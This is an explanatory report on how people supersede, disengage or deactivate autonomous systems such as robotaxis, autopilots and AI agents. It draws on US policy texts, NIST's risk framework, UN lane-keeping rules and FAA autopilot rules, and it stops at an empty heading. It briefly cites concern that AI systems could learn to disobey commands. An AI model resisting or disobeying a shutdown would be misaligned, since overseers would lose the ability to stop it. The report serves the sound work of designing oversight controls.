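# Overriding, disengaging and deactivating autonomous systems

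## The three controls and where the distinction comes from

An autonomous system is a machine or computer program that carries out a task without a person directing each step. Examples include driverless cars, aircraft autopilots, factory robots, insulin pumps that calculate their own doses and software agents that act on a user's accounts. Any of them can do the wrong thing, or do what its designers intended in conditions they did not foresee. The people responsible then need a way to take back the task or stop the system.

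The three controls are supersession, disengagement and deactivation. *Supersession* means that a person or another process takes over the system's task, and the task continues. An *override*, a human action that displaces the system's output, is one form of supersession. For example, a pilot who pulls back on the control column while the autopilot is descending overrides it. *Disengagement* means taking the system out of operation so that it can resume under its existing approval. *Deactivation* means taking the system out of use permanently, so that running it again needs new work or new approval.

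### Three questions that tell them apart

For each control, the table shows whether the task goes on, who or what commands it next, and what must happen before the system may run again. The example is an automated car with a steering wheel and an employee of the operating company in the driver's seat.

| Control | What happens | Does the trip go on? | Who or what drives next? | What must happen before the system drives again? |
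|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supersession | The car misreads some roadworks and the employee takes the wheel | Yes | The employee | The employee switches the system back on |
| Disengagement | A sensor fails; the car pulls over and stops | No | Nobody, while the car stands there | A technician replaces the sensor and the company releases the car under its existing approval |
| Deactivation | The company withdraws the driving software for good | Only if someone else drives | A person or a different system | New engineering work or a new approval |

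People often use the controls in sequence. The employee takes the wheel (supersession) and drives to the depot, where a technician takes the automated driving out of operation until a new sensor arrives (disengagement). The company may then conclude that no sensor will fix the fault and withdraw the software (deactivation). The roadside stop in the table may also involve a supersession, if the main computer has failed and a backup computer takes over to steer the car the last two hundred metres to the kerb.

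Asking who commands the task also helps identify cases where the task continues with no one in command, though nobody chose this. For example, a car can keep moving after its software has stopped steering, while the employee believes the software is still in control.

Deactivating a system withdraws permission to run it again. This has little to do with whether the software still exists, so a company can deactivate a system and keep a copy for investigators. If the company leaves a system switched off for years without deciding whether it may run again, the system is only disengaged, because anyone with ordinary authority may still start it.

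### Where the wording comes from

The vocabulary developed in American government documents between 2019 and 2023. In October 2019 the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, proposed five ethical principles for military AI. The fifth principle in its *AI Principles*, "governable", called for "human or automated disengagement or deactivation" of deployed systems that show unintended escalatory or other behaviour.

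In a footnote, the board explained why it had not asked for AI systems that people can always disable completely. The department already cannot turn off or recall some non-AI systems after a certain point, and holding AI to a stricter standard could constrain it. The board added that worries about AI systems learning to disobey commands were "not unreasonable". The phrase therefore began as a compromise that called for an ability to stop the system but did not require that ability to last through every phase of use. An assessment of such a control should therefore establish when it stops working.

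The Defense Department adopted the principles on 24 February 2020. Its *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* keeps "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems" that show unintended behaviour, but drops the board's words "human or automated". Lieutenant General Shanahan of the department's Joint AI Center attributed most of the differences from the board's text to lawyers, according to the Air Force Times' *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence*. The adopted wording still allows an automatic monitor to stop a system, but no longer shows that the board had one in mind. Neither version has a word for someone else continuing the task.

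Executive Order 13960 of December 2020, on AI in civilian federal agencies, introduced "supersede" (Federal Register, 2020). Under section 3(g), agencies should maintain mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI applications whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with their intended use or with the order. The order does not define the three verbs or give a reason for adding "supersede". A plausible reason is that a civilian agency usually has to keep processing claims or answering the public after it loses confidence in its software.

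The order also widened the grounds for acting. The military principle concerned unintended behaviour, whereas the order also covers outcomes, so it would cover a benefits model that runs exactly as programmed but turns away eligible people. The duty is weakly worded, though. Agencies "shall" test their applications regularly, but the sentence about the three controls uses only "should". The order excludes defense and intelligence agencies, AI research, and AI inside common commercial products such as word processors. Section 5 requires agencies to plan either to bring a non-compliant application into line or to "retire" it, which is another word for deactivating it.

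The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards, then took up the three verbs in its AI Risk Management Framework. The agency released the framework on 26 January 2023 for voluntary use, as NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* records. It sorts the work of managing AI risk into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and breaks each into numbered outcomes. The relevant outcome in NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) is MANAGE 2.4, and it comes apart into four checks:

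- the organisation has mechanisms for superseding, disengaging or deactivating an AI system when the way it performs, or what results from it, does not fit its intended use;
- it applies those mechanisms;
- it has assigned the responsibilities for them;
- the people concerned understand those responsibilities.

The executive order required only the mechanisms. NIST's additions matter to anyone assessing a real control, because a stop button that no one was assigned to press would have satisfied section 3(g). The "or" in MANAGE 2.4 still leaves a loophole, because an organisation that can only decommission a system, and cannot pause it or carry on without it, could argue that it meets the text as written. The framework is also voluntary, so MANAGE 2.4 binds an organisation only where a law, a contract or its own policy requires it.

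NIST lists the three verbs without sharply defining them. It comes closest in its Playbook, a companion set of suggestions. The chapter on the manage function, *Manage*, puts "bypassing" in brackets after "superseding" and joins "deactivating" to "decommissioning" with a slash. It doesn't explain "disengaging", and of the eight actions it suggests under MANAGE 2.4, five mention bypassing and none mentions disengagement. One of the eight has "supersede, bypass or deactivate", which suggests that superseding and bypassing are different, despite the earlier brackets. NIST also writes of "temporary and/or permanent decommissioning", and the temporary kind is presumably what it elsewhere calls disengaging.

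"Bypass" describes a route around a component but does not specify whether anyone is doing the component's job. A hospital that bypasses a faulty triage model may have nurses sorting the patients instead, or it may leave them waiting unsorted. NIST does recommend redundant or backup systems to keep operations going, which brings its meaning close to supersession, but the word "bypass" does not itself imply a replacement. "Decommissioned" is also ambiguous in a log if it can mean temporary removal, since a later reader cannot tell whether a manager may restart the system or whether restarting it needs fresh approval. NIST usefully applies the verbs to a model, a component or an entire system, so an order to deactivate should specify which.

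The same phrasing has since been used in commercial compliance work, in control AAT-15.2 of the Secure Controls Framework, a catalogue of 1,534 controls in 34 domains (*Responsibility To Supersede, Deactivate and/or Disengage AI & Autonomous Technologies*, 2026). The publisher's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026) cross-references the catalogue to NIST's framework. AAT-15.2 repeats NIST's verbs and its test of intended use, again without definitions. It usefully adds that organisations must set criteria for acting, but a policy document could satisfy its call for mechanisms "to define the criteria and responsible party(ies)". Taken alone, AAT-15.2 is weaker than MANAGE 2.4, which requires that the means of stopping the system exist and be in use.

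NIST is now revising the framework. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023). MANAGE 2.4 mentions none of these, so the instruction gives no reason to expect a change there, although NIST may change more than the plan requires. NIST will update its *AI RMF Playbook* only after it finishes the framework, so the Playbook's glosses will probably remain for a while after the present framework is replaced. In April 2026 NIST also released a concept note for a companion profile on critical infrastructure. Until the revision appears, the 2023 text of MANAGE 2.4 is the one to cite.

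### The same words with other meanings

These terms have conflicting, sometimes opposite, meanings in different industries. In process plants, such as refineries and chemical works, an "override" often disables a protection. For example, an instrument may shut a feed valve whenever the pressure in a vessel climbs too high. To test the instrument, a technician overrides the shutdown, and the plant keeps running without that protection. "Bypass" can also mean switching off a protective function in these plants, whereas NIST uses it to mean taking the AI component out of the path.

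The Defense Department's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, which the Defense Innovation Board quotes, covers some weapons that allow human operators to "override operation of the weapon system". Here, overriding means putting a person in charge of a machine, whereas the refinery technician's override removes a safeguard. A specification that reads "operators shall be able to override the system" could therefore produce either a manual takeover or a switch that silences an alarm, depending on who builds it.

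In car rules, "deactivation" can mean switching the automated driving off for one trip. The driver presses a button, steers home and can use the system again the next morning. By the three questions, this is a supersession, because the trip continues, the driver commands it, and nothing prevents the driver from using the system again.

"Control" is also ambiguous. In engineering it usually means steering a system's behaviour towards a desired result, often with continuous feedback. In *The Singapore Consensus*, a statement of research priorities in AI safety, Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) use it to mean monitoring a system after its creation and intervening where needed. They don't claim that their usage is better than others, and they note that authors in the field work with "non-equivalent definitions". Control in their sense includes supersession, disengagement and deactivation, which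 are all interventions, and the monitoring that prompts them.

The newest American guidance uses different verbs. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, recommends mechanisms to "block, contain, or terminate" the activity of AI agents. "Super intelligence" is the term these agencies now use for advanced AI. NIST has also renamed its general AI page *Super intelligence* (2017), though the risk framework listed there keeps its old title. None of the three verbs indicates whether the agent may run again. The agencies treat that as a separate step, placing the shutdown of undesired activity in the response stage and the checking and strengthening of containment before agents resume in the recovery stage. A terminated agent could therefore be either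 disengaged or deactivated, and this is unclear until someone decides whether it may run again.

### Safe states, and systems that cannot simply stop

Stopping a system helps only if it results in what engineers call a *safe state*, a condition of the system and its surroundings in which the hazard is acceptably low. For example, a stopped car is in a safe state in a lay-by but not in the middle lane of a motorway. For automated vehicles, the corresponding term is *minimal risk condition*, the stable stopped state that the vehicle must reach when it cannot complete its trip.

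Many machines are safe once they have stopped, so their designers can make them *fail-safe* by having a fault trigger the stop, as when a factory robot's brakes clamp if the power fails. An off switch, by contrast, does nothing until a person or a monitor detects the problem and uses it. The two are easy to confuse. *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for AI Development, Use*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, for example, described the Pentagon's ability to disengage or deactivate its AI as "a fail safe".

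Other systems, which engineers call *fail-operational*, have to keep working through a fault. An aircraft's flight controls must not stop at ten thousand metres, and a ventilator must not stop while a patient depends on it. Designers therefore provide a second channel that carries on when the first fails. In the vocabulary of the three controls, the second channel supersedes the first, and the repair crew disengages the faulty channel later, when the aircraft is on the ground or the patient is on another machine.

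The same system can belong to both classes within a minute. If its computer fails at motorway speed, the automated car must keep steering and braking until it reaches the lay-by, where it can safely do nothing. A program that answers trivia questions can stop between any two words, but an agent that is moving money between two accounts may have taken it out of one and not yet paid it into the other. The agent may also leave behind a *pending action*, an instruction already issued that can still take effect after the system has stopped.

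The official texts allow for both kinds of system without naming them. Under MEASURE 2.6 of the risk framework, NIST expects organisations to demonstrate that an AI system "can fail safely", particularly if someone makes it operate beyond the limits of its knowledge. Halting would meet that expectation for some systems but endanger people in others. The Defense Innovation Board was more specific. It said that a system that detects it has left its intended domain may in some cases need a "reach-back" to a human operator for guidance, and in others should halt. Halting is the right design only if the halted system and everything around it are in a safe state. Otherwise, someone or something else has to be ready to take over the task before the system stops performing it.

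## Choosing the control that a failure calls for

Someone who sees an autonomous system fail often has to choose a control before knowing the cause. Five questions narrow the choice, and they work best in this order:

1. Is stopping dangerous in itself? If it is, something must keep performing the task until the system reaches a safe state, so supersession comes first.
2. How much time is left before the harm becomes unavoidable? If a person needs longer than that to take effective control, an automatic mechanism has to act.
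3. Is a competent substitute free to take the task now? If so, the task can continue. If not, and stopping is safe, disengage the system.
4. Does the fault lie in one output, one unit or every copy? The answer determines how much of the system to supersede or stop.
5. Can anyone repair the fault under the existing approval? If so, disengagement is enough. If not, the system needs deactivating.

In the first seconds or minutes, the choice of control depends on how dangerous it is to stop the system, how much time is left, and who or what can take over. Working out how many systems have the fault and how to repair it can usually wait until the immediate danger has passed. If an operator starts by checking whether a whole fleet of cars has the fault, there may no longer be time for a remote driver to steer the one failing car to the kerb.

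John McDermid's *Human control of AI and autonomy* (University of York, 2019) sets out much of this logic. People can override a system only if they have the time, knowledge and skill. Their knowledge should come from somewhere other than the system, or they may simply click "OK" on whatever it proposes. If people can't intervene but stopping is harmless, an automatic off switch is enough, as on stock exchanges that suspend trading in a share when its price leaves a set range. Systems that cannot simply stop need time to reach a state of minimum risk, perhaps a few tens of seconds for a car and several days for a ship.

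During a failure, it is better to consider the danger of stopping before considering the human, the reverse of McDermid's order, because designers can mostly work out in advance whether stopping is dangerous. The hardest case is a system that cannot safely stop and has no substitute. It has to continue by itself, perhaps at reduced speed, to a place where it can stop. Nobody can improvise that ability once the fault has appeared, so designers should not deploy the system unless they can show beforehand that it has it.

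### Simple, sequenced and coordinated stops

Whether stopping is dangerous depends on what the system is holding back and what is moving around it. *The Law of Stop*, by law professor Oren Perez (2026), compares three older technologies on this point. In the simplest case, a rider's clothing catches in an escalator. Anyone nearby can see the hazard and press the button, and the machine halts at once. Stopping usually makes riders safer, but an abrupt halt can throw them off their feet, so in non-emergencies Washington's transit authority used a slower "glide stop" that brought the steps to rest within 60 inches.

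Operators shut down a process plant in a fixed order because the running process controls heat, pressure and reacting chemicals, and cutting the power or closing the wrong valve can release them. Automatic shutdown equipment, relief valves and physical containment provide backup. Machinery standards similarly distinguish between cutting power immediately and stopping under control. A person or an automatic system still has to start the shutdown. At DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, the control room received several high-pressure alarms, but the staff blamed a familiar problem with condensate. The release of methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical, killed four workers.

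Stopping a train has to be coordinated, because it changes what the trains behind can safely do. The Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book required the guard of a stalled train to go back along the line for at least three-quarters of a mile, laying small explosive charges on the rail to warn the next driver. On current British trains, a passenger alarm applies the brakes if the train is at a platform. Between stations, the train keeps moving while the driver decides where to stop, since passengers can get out safely at the next platform.

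The kind of stop a machine needs can depend on its surroundings. A robotaxi that halts on a busy road obstructs the traffic behind it. On 31 March 2026, more than 100 Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in Wuhan, China, some of them in heavy traffic, leaving passengers inside for up to 90 minutes. The account, *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously* (Spooky, 2026), comes from a minor outlet drawing on the city's traffic police and gives no cause. Perez adds a fourth kind of stop, for AI agents whose parts belong to several companies, and it has its own problems.

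Operators also have to ask what will keep the system safe after it stops. In July 2013 a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil was parked overnight on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. The engineer had set too few hand brakes to hold it, so it also relied on air brakes supplied by a running locomotive. When that locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut off its fuel, as Perez recounts. This was a reasonable response to the fire, but it stopped the engine that supplied the brakes, and the air pressure leaked away. After hours at a standstill, the train rolled into the town, and the resulting fire killed 47 people.

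### The time left depends on the substitute

The time available depends on what the substitute can do. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, measured this with simulated robot arms moving objects. They saved the state of each attempt at regular intervals, restarted it many times from each saved point, and counted how often the robot still finished the task. They called a point recoverable if their cautious estimate of the chance of success was at least one half.

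For one control program, 66 attempts had failed. If the robot carried on, only 14 of them contained a recoverable point. The number rose to 34 when the researchers could choose between carrying on and a scripted recovery, in which the arm froze, let go of anything it held, drew back and tried again. Among failures with a recoverable point, the last such point typically came at step 44 of 220 if the robot carried on, and at step 64 with the script. For a deliberately weakened version of the program, the same script cut the recoverable failures from 51 to 41 out of 87. A backup that helps in one condition can do harm in another, so its designers need to test it in the states in which it will take over.

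Detection also often came too late. When the robot could only carry on, every detector the researchers tested raised its alarm after the last recoverable point in more than half of the cases they could compare. This was partly due to the task, since in many attempts that point came so early that random alarms often missed it too. The results come from simulation, and every failure was an attempt that ran out of time, so the figures don't transfer to cars or aircraft. But they give designers a reason to measure the warning time for each response separately.

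### Kind and scope are separate choices

A control has a kind, which is supersession, disengagement or deactivation, and a scope, which is how much of the system it covers, from one output to every copy in the world. People easily confuse the two because a large stop feels final. A company that suspends 10,000 cars on Friday and may release them on Monday under the same approval has disengaged them, while a company that permanently withdraws a single prototype has deactivated it.

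In 2026, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, limited one pause in service by type of road and another by region. In May it paused freeway rides while its street service continued, according to the Miami Herald. A day earlier, SFist (2026) reported, it had suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and cars driving into flooded areas.

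The freeway rides returned gradually from late July, but on 5 November three cars entered a closed construction zone on a California freeway. Six days later the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, and the company paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). Street service continued, as did freeway testing with specialists behind the wheel. The pause is disengagement in Phoenix or Miami, where Waymo chose it. In California, freeway driving has moved closer to deactivation, even though the software is the same, because Waymo must first satisfy the regulator that its cars can handle such hazards.

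In March 2019, after two crashes, the US Federal Aviation Administration barred all Boeing 737 MAX aircraft from flying before investigators had found the cause. Those already in the air could continue to the nearest planned landing. The aircraft flew again only after new software, new pilot training and recertification, as Perez recounts. By the definitions used here, the original configuration was deactivated, even though the aircraft returned to service. Tesla's 2023 recall over its Autosteer feature covered two million cars but took none of them off the road, because the remedy was a software update that added warnings and restrictions.

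Providers of AI models have a similar range of controls. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists limiting the rate of use, suspending one customer, retiring one version of a model and shutting down the platform. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) classifies responses to real incidents and includes a category for restrictions limited to particular contexts, regions or sectors. *Deployment Corrections* (2023) argues for having such options because a full shutdown can break every application that depends on the model, which could lead to deaths in some industries. In one of its scenarios, a provider limits most users but exempts pre-approved safety-critical customers, such as emergency services.

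Operators can limit a control to the affected part of a system only if someone has built a way to separate that part. In June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. According to Perez, the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. It restored access in stages, finishing on 1 July.

Choosing the scope of a stop starts with establishing whether other copies of the system share the cause of the failure. A cracked sensor affects one car, whereas a mistake in the software that interprets the sensor affects every car running that version. Similarity alone may not justify a wide stop. After the Deepwater Horizon blowout in 2010, a US court blocked a six-month halt to deepwater drilling partly because the government had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The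 government then issued a new order with the same effect, so the ruling did not settle how much evidence of a shared fault is enough.

### When repair is no longer an answer

Scope leaves open whether the system should ever come back. NIST's Playbook lists five circumstances in which an organisation may need one of the three controls:

- the system reaches the end of its lifetime;
- the risks exceed the thresholds the organisation tolerates;
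- adequate mitigation is beyond the organisation's capacity;
- the mitigation that is feasible would not meet regulations, laws, norms or standards;
- monitoring detects an impending risk, and nobody can find or apply a mitigation in time.

NIST does not say which control suits each of these circumstances, but the five questions help to decide. An organisation should deactivate a system at the end of its lifetime. When a risk is impending, it should supersede or disengage the system, whichever is safe and fast enough, because it can decide later whether to withdraw the system permanently. If the organisation lacks the capacity to fix the fault, it can disengage the system while it looks for a supplier who can, and deactivate it if there is none. If no lawful repair exists, waiting will not help, so the organisation should deactivate the system.

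When the same kind of failure recurs after a repair, another quick correction is less likely to work, and the case for requiring new approval is stronger. California's regulator, for example, cited the fact that Waymo's cars had continued to enter construction zones after the corrective actions that followed the May incidents.

### What an alarm justifies

The circumstance that mentions tolerance thresholds needs a number. A control's *trigger* is the observation or threshold that justifies using it, and setting a trigger means weighing false alarms against missed faults. The figures in the following example are invented.

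Suppose each robot in a delivery fleet has a 1 in 10,000 chance of developing a serious fault in any given hour. Its detector catches 99% of faults and gives a false alarm in 1 of every 1,000 hours without a fault. Over a million robot-hours, the fleet will have about 100 faults, and the detectors will catch about 99 of them and give about 1,000 false alarms. Only about 9% of alarms will therefore indicate a real fault. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* describes the same effect in cars, where collisions are so rare that even a sensitive detector with a low false-alarm rate can produce mostly false warnings.

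If a faulty robot that keeps running causes a loss of 100,000, ignoring the alarm has an expected cost of 9% of that, or about 9,000. Having a remote operator take over costs 50 and averts either 90% or 99% of the loss, depending on the operator's skill and the connection quality. Stopping the robot costs 500, and suspending all 100 robots costs 200,000. Both stops are assumed to be harmless and to avert the whole loss on the robots they cover. The table gives the expected total cost of each response to a single alarm.

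| Response to one alarm | If a real fault affects only this robot | If a real fault affects all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 9,009 | about 901,000 |
| Remote takeover that averts 90% | 951 | about 893,000 |
| Remote takeover that averts 99% | 140 | about 892,000 |
| Stop this robot | 500 | about 892,000 |
| Suspend all 100 | 200,000 | 200,000 |

If the fault is confined to one robot, the better takeover costs least, and stopping the robot costs less than the weaker takeover. Stopping and takeover cost the same when the takeover averts about 95% of the loss. If the fault is shared, suspending the fleet costs by far the least of the responses in the table, because the other 99 robots are exposed to the same loss if they keep running. The operator will seldom know which column of the table applies. On these figures, suspension becomes worthwhile once the chance that a real fault is shared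 exceeds about 22%.

"Shared" here means that the other 99 robots have the fault but have not yet met the conditions that trigger it. If the fault were active in all of them, about 98 of their detectors would sound within the hour. A second alarm is weak evidence of a common cause, because one occurs by chance among the other 99 robots in about one hour in ten. A dozen alarms would be strong evidence.

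Several changes would alter the choice:

- If a technician confirms the fault, stopping the one robot costs 500 and even the better takeover costs 1,050. Suspending the fleet is then worthwhile at only a 2% chance that the fault is shared.
- If faults were ten times rarer, an alarm would be right about 1% of the time, and the weaker takeover, at 148, would beat stopping.
- If stopping in the road carried a 1 in 100 chance of another 100,000 loss, a stop would cost 1,500, and the weaker takeover would again be preferable.
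- If 100 competent remote operators were free at once, taking over every robot would cost about 95,000 even at 90% effectiveness, less than half the price of suspension. A company with ten operators does not have that choice.

There is a general rule behind the comparison. Motro, Ghosh and Bhat (2017), in *Optimal Alarms for Vehicular Collision Detection*, show that an alarm is worth raising when the probability of the event exceeds

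F / (F + M),

where F is the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a missed event. If a missed collision is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 in 11, or 9.1%, and the robot's 9.0% narrowly fails to reach it. Stopping one robot has a much lower threshold, 0.5%, because 500 is small beside 100,000. (M is 99,500 here, since the operator pays for the stop even when the fault is real.) If a fault is confined to one robot, no probability justifies suspending the fleet, which costs more than the loss it would prevent.

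Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues approach the problem from the other side and ask how many false alarms a stop can afford. Simplified, their formula for the highest worthwhile false-alarm rate is

f* = p / (1 − p) × d × S / C,

where p is the share of runs that fail, d the share of failures the detector catches, S the saving from stopping a failing run early and C the cost of stopping a sound one. The delivery robots could afford false alarms in about 2% of sound hours, twenty times their actual rate.

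In the simulated experiments, 11–14% of attempts failed. These failures only wasted time, and the researchers counted a reset as ten times the running time of a typical successful attempt. For resets to save time overall, even an otherwise perfect detector could raise false alarms in only 2.0–3.3% of successful attempts. One real detector needed a rate below 1.01% but gave false alarms in 7.25% of successful attempts, so resetting at every alarm lost more time than never intervening. Sending the alarms to the scripted recovery instead cut the extra time lost by a factor of 3 to 13 across the detectors tested, but was still not clearly better than leaving the robot alone. An organisation should therefore set the threshold for each control separately, using the false-alarm rate it observes in service.

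False alarms also reduce operators' trust, which the robot example does not account for. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) contrasts lift doors with an automatic system that steers aircraft away from the ground. Lift doors can reopen needlessly without much harm because passengers can usually take the stairs, but pilots came to trust the aircraft system only because its designers kept false alarms very rare. Running day and night, the 100 delivery robots would produce between two and three false alarms a day and a true one about every four days. An operator who has seen ten false alarms for each real fault may start waiting for a second sign before acting, and may then take over too late to avert 90% of the loss.

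## Superseding a system with a person or a backup process

When a person decides to take over from a machine, their commands still have to reach the *actuators*, the parts that steer, brake or move the control surfaces. An *arbiter*, a piece of software or sometimes a mechanical linkage, sits between the controllers and the actuators and determines whose commands get through. Some arbiters compare commands, so that a car follows the stronger of the driver's and the software's braking commands. Others disconnect one controller and connect another, or blend the two commands.

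*A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) classifies 361 requirements from standards, technical reports and research papers. It distinguishes between how authority is allocated while a system runs, which can change from minute to minute, and the fixed limits on that allocation, such as a person's power to override. Designers would do well to separate the two in the arbiter as well, so that a routine change to how it assigns tasks cannot remove the override.

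"Disengagement" in aviation rules, like "deactivation" in car rules, can mean a supersession, where the pilot takes over from the autopilot. To avoid confusion, this report uses "switch off" for a driver's automation and "disconnect" for a pilot's autopilot.

### What counts as an override

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the conditions for approving automated lane keeping, in which software steers the car and controls its speed at up to 130 km/h. Drivers may use it only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. They can watch something on the car's screen while the system drives, but must stay available to take over. The regulation defines an override as a driver's input that has priority over the system while the system remains active, and different inputs have different effects.

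| What the driver does | What happens |
|---|---|
| Steers with more than a set force for more than a set time | The driver's steering takes effect and the system switches off |
| Brakes harder than the system while holding the wheel | The driver's braking takes effect and the system switches off |
| Brakes harder than the system without holding the wheel | The driver's braking takes effect, but the system keeps steering and asks the driver to take over |
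| Operates the indicator | The system keeps driving and asks the driver to take over |
| Uses the off switch | The system switches off if the driver has control of the steering |

The rule in the third row prevents the task from continuing with no one in command. If pressing the brake pedal switched everything off, a driver with both hands off the wheel would be in a car that nobody was steering. Pressing the accelerator works similarly, except that manufacturers need not let it override the system at all.

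The regulation gives no figure for the steering force. Manufacturers choose the force and duration and justify them to the body that tests the car, so two approved models may need different pulls on the wheel. The threshold must also vary with signs that the driver is attentive, such as looking at the road or the mirrors. Presumably a pull should override the system sooner when the driver is watching the traffic than when the driver is reaching for a dropped phone. The off switch also needs protection against accidental use, such as requiring a long press, a double press or two simultaneous inputs.

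Drivers also need to know whether they or the system is driving. While the system is active, the car must show a symbol marked "A" or "AUTO", or a standard equivalent, and a second indication that the driver can notice without looking straight at it, such as a light on the steering wheel. When the system switches off, the light goes out. Drivers can easily miss this, so the car must also make a sound, unless an audible request to take over came first. No other function that continuously steers or controls speed may start automatically at that point, although emergency braking stays on. This spares the driver from guessing how much help remains.

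### The transition demand, step by step

When the software starts the handover, the regulation calls its request a *transition demand*. It proceeds as follows:

1. The software detects that it will have to hand over. If it knows the reason in advance, as with a motorway exit, it must ask early enough that the car could still stop before that point if nobody responded. For roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings or a fault, it must ask as soon as it detects the problem. It must also ask if the driver unfastens the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second.
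2. At the start of the demand, the car gives a visual signal together with a sound, a vibration or both. It displays a picture of hands on a steering wheel and suspends whatever the driver was watching on the built-in screen.
3. The car continues to drive itself. It may slow down, but it should not normally stop.
4. Within 4 seconds, the warning must escalate and include something the driver can feel, and it stays escalated until the demand ends.
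5. The driver can take over by using the off switch or by overriding the system. Taking hold of the wheel is also enough if the software confirms that the driver is attentive.
6. If the driver has not taken over, the car begins an automatic stop, no earlier than 10 seconds after the start of the demand. After a severe failure, it may begin the stop immediately.

In 10 seconds, a car covers about 167 m at 60 km/h and 361 m at 130 km/h. The regulation requires sensors to detect objects at least 46 m ahead at 60 km/h and 150 m ahead at 130 km/h. At either speed, the car may therefore travel more than twice its minimum sensing range before an unanswered demand to take over leads to a stop. The required ranges are based on how quickly the car can brake, and leave no time for a distracted person to look up. If a stationary lorry appears at 150 m, the software has to respond, so the regulation makes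 the active system responsible for managing all situations, including failures.

The warning distance must be longer for an exit that the software knows about, because it includes the stop. If the car holds its speed for 10 seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s², the strongest braking the regulation normally intends for this manoeuvre, it needs about 200 m from 60 km/h and about 525 m from 130 km/h.

The car takes even longer to start stopping if the driver falls asleep. The software may rely on signs of availability, such as blinking or head movements, that are up to 30 seconds old. It then warns the driver for up to 15 seconds before demanding that they take over, and that demand lasts at least another 10 seconds. A car at 130 km/h could cover almost 2 km between the driver's last sign of wakefulness and the start of the stop. This delay is acceptable only if the software can keep driving safely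 for that long.

These rules come from the version of the regulation that took effect in January 2023. Its four supplements up to June 2025 concern other matters, such as lane changes and electromagnetic interference (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*, 2022). A further amendment was due for a vote in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, so manufacturers should check the latest consolidated text. The next supplement, due for a vote in March 2027, deals with approval procedures and safety management (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*, 2026).

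A broader regulation is pending. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported in June that a UN forum had approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving. The headline was premature because governments can still object. United Nations (2026) notified them of the draft on 30 July, and the draft will fail if more than a fifth of the parties to the underlying agreement object within six months.

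### Disconnecting an autopilot

In the United States, section 25.1329 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR, *§ 25.1329 Flight guidance system*) requires airliners and other large aeroplanes to have quick-disconnect controls for each pilot, with one for the autopilot on the control wheel and one for the automatic throttle on the thrust levers. *AC 25 1329 1C*, a 2014 advisory circular from the Federal Aviation Administration, explains how to meet the rule. Pilots should be able to find the button without looking and press it without changing their grip or nudging the wheel.

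When the autopilot disconnects, both pilots must get a visual and an audible warning that is distinct from every other warning in the cockpit. This applies even if one of them pressed the button on purpose, since the other may not have noticed. The sound should continue until a pilot acknowledges the warning by silencing it, for example by pressing the button again.

Pilots can also override the autopilot by moving the controls against it. Under FAA guidance, the autopilot should disconnect when the force on the controls shows that the pilot means to overpower it, but not when someone bumps the control column while getting into the seat. On some aircraft, 25 pounds (about 11 kilograms of force) has proved suitable, with higher thresholds for approach and landing, where an accidental disconnection would be most disruptive.

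A steady push below the disconnect threshold creates a different danger. Suppose a pilot pushes gently on the column to help the aircraft descend while the autopilot is still set to hold altitude. The autopilot may adjust the *trim* in the opposite direction. Trim balances the aircraft so that it holds its attitude without constant pressure on the controls. If the autopilot then disconnects, or the pilot lets go, the nose can pitch up abruptly. The rule therefore prohibits the autopilot from creating a potential hazard when the crew applies an override force, whether or not the force is enough to disconnect it.

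An autopilot can also hide a problem until it disconnects. If ice builds up unevenly on the wings, the autopilot compensates with more and more control until it reaches its limit. If it disconnects then, the aircraft can roll suddenly and surprise the pilot. Under the FAA's remedy, which it calls "bark before bite", an alert should come early enough for the crew to put their hands on the controls and disconnect the autopilot themselves.

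The rule also limits the jolt that a disconnection may cause. In normal conditions, the jolt must be well within the crew's ability to handle. In rare conditions or after a failure, it may cause non-fatal injuries, but recovery must not demand exceptional skill or strength.

Manufacturers must also assess what would happen if the quick-disconnect button failed. If the assessment shows that pilots need another way to disengage the autopilot, the FAA accepts methods such as switching off the control that engaged it, but not pulling a circuit breaker.

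The aviation rule allows a quicker takeover than the lane-keeping rules but does less to protect against an unready person taking control. A pilot can disconnect the autopilot with a thumb press, without any check that they are looking ahead. If the autopilot disconnects by itself, a pilot has to take control immediately, whereas the car keeps driving during its demand that the driver take over. The difference makes sense for an airliner, which has two trained pilots at the controls and usually some height to spare. A designer who copied the aviation button into a car would be assuming that the driver is as prepared to take over as an airline pilot, which the lane-keeping rules do not assume.

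### Switching to a simpler controller

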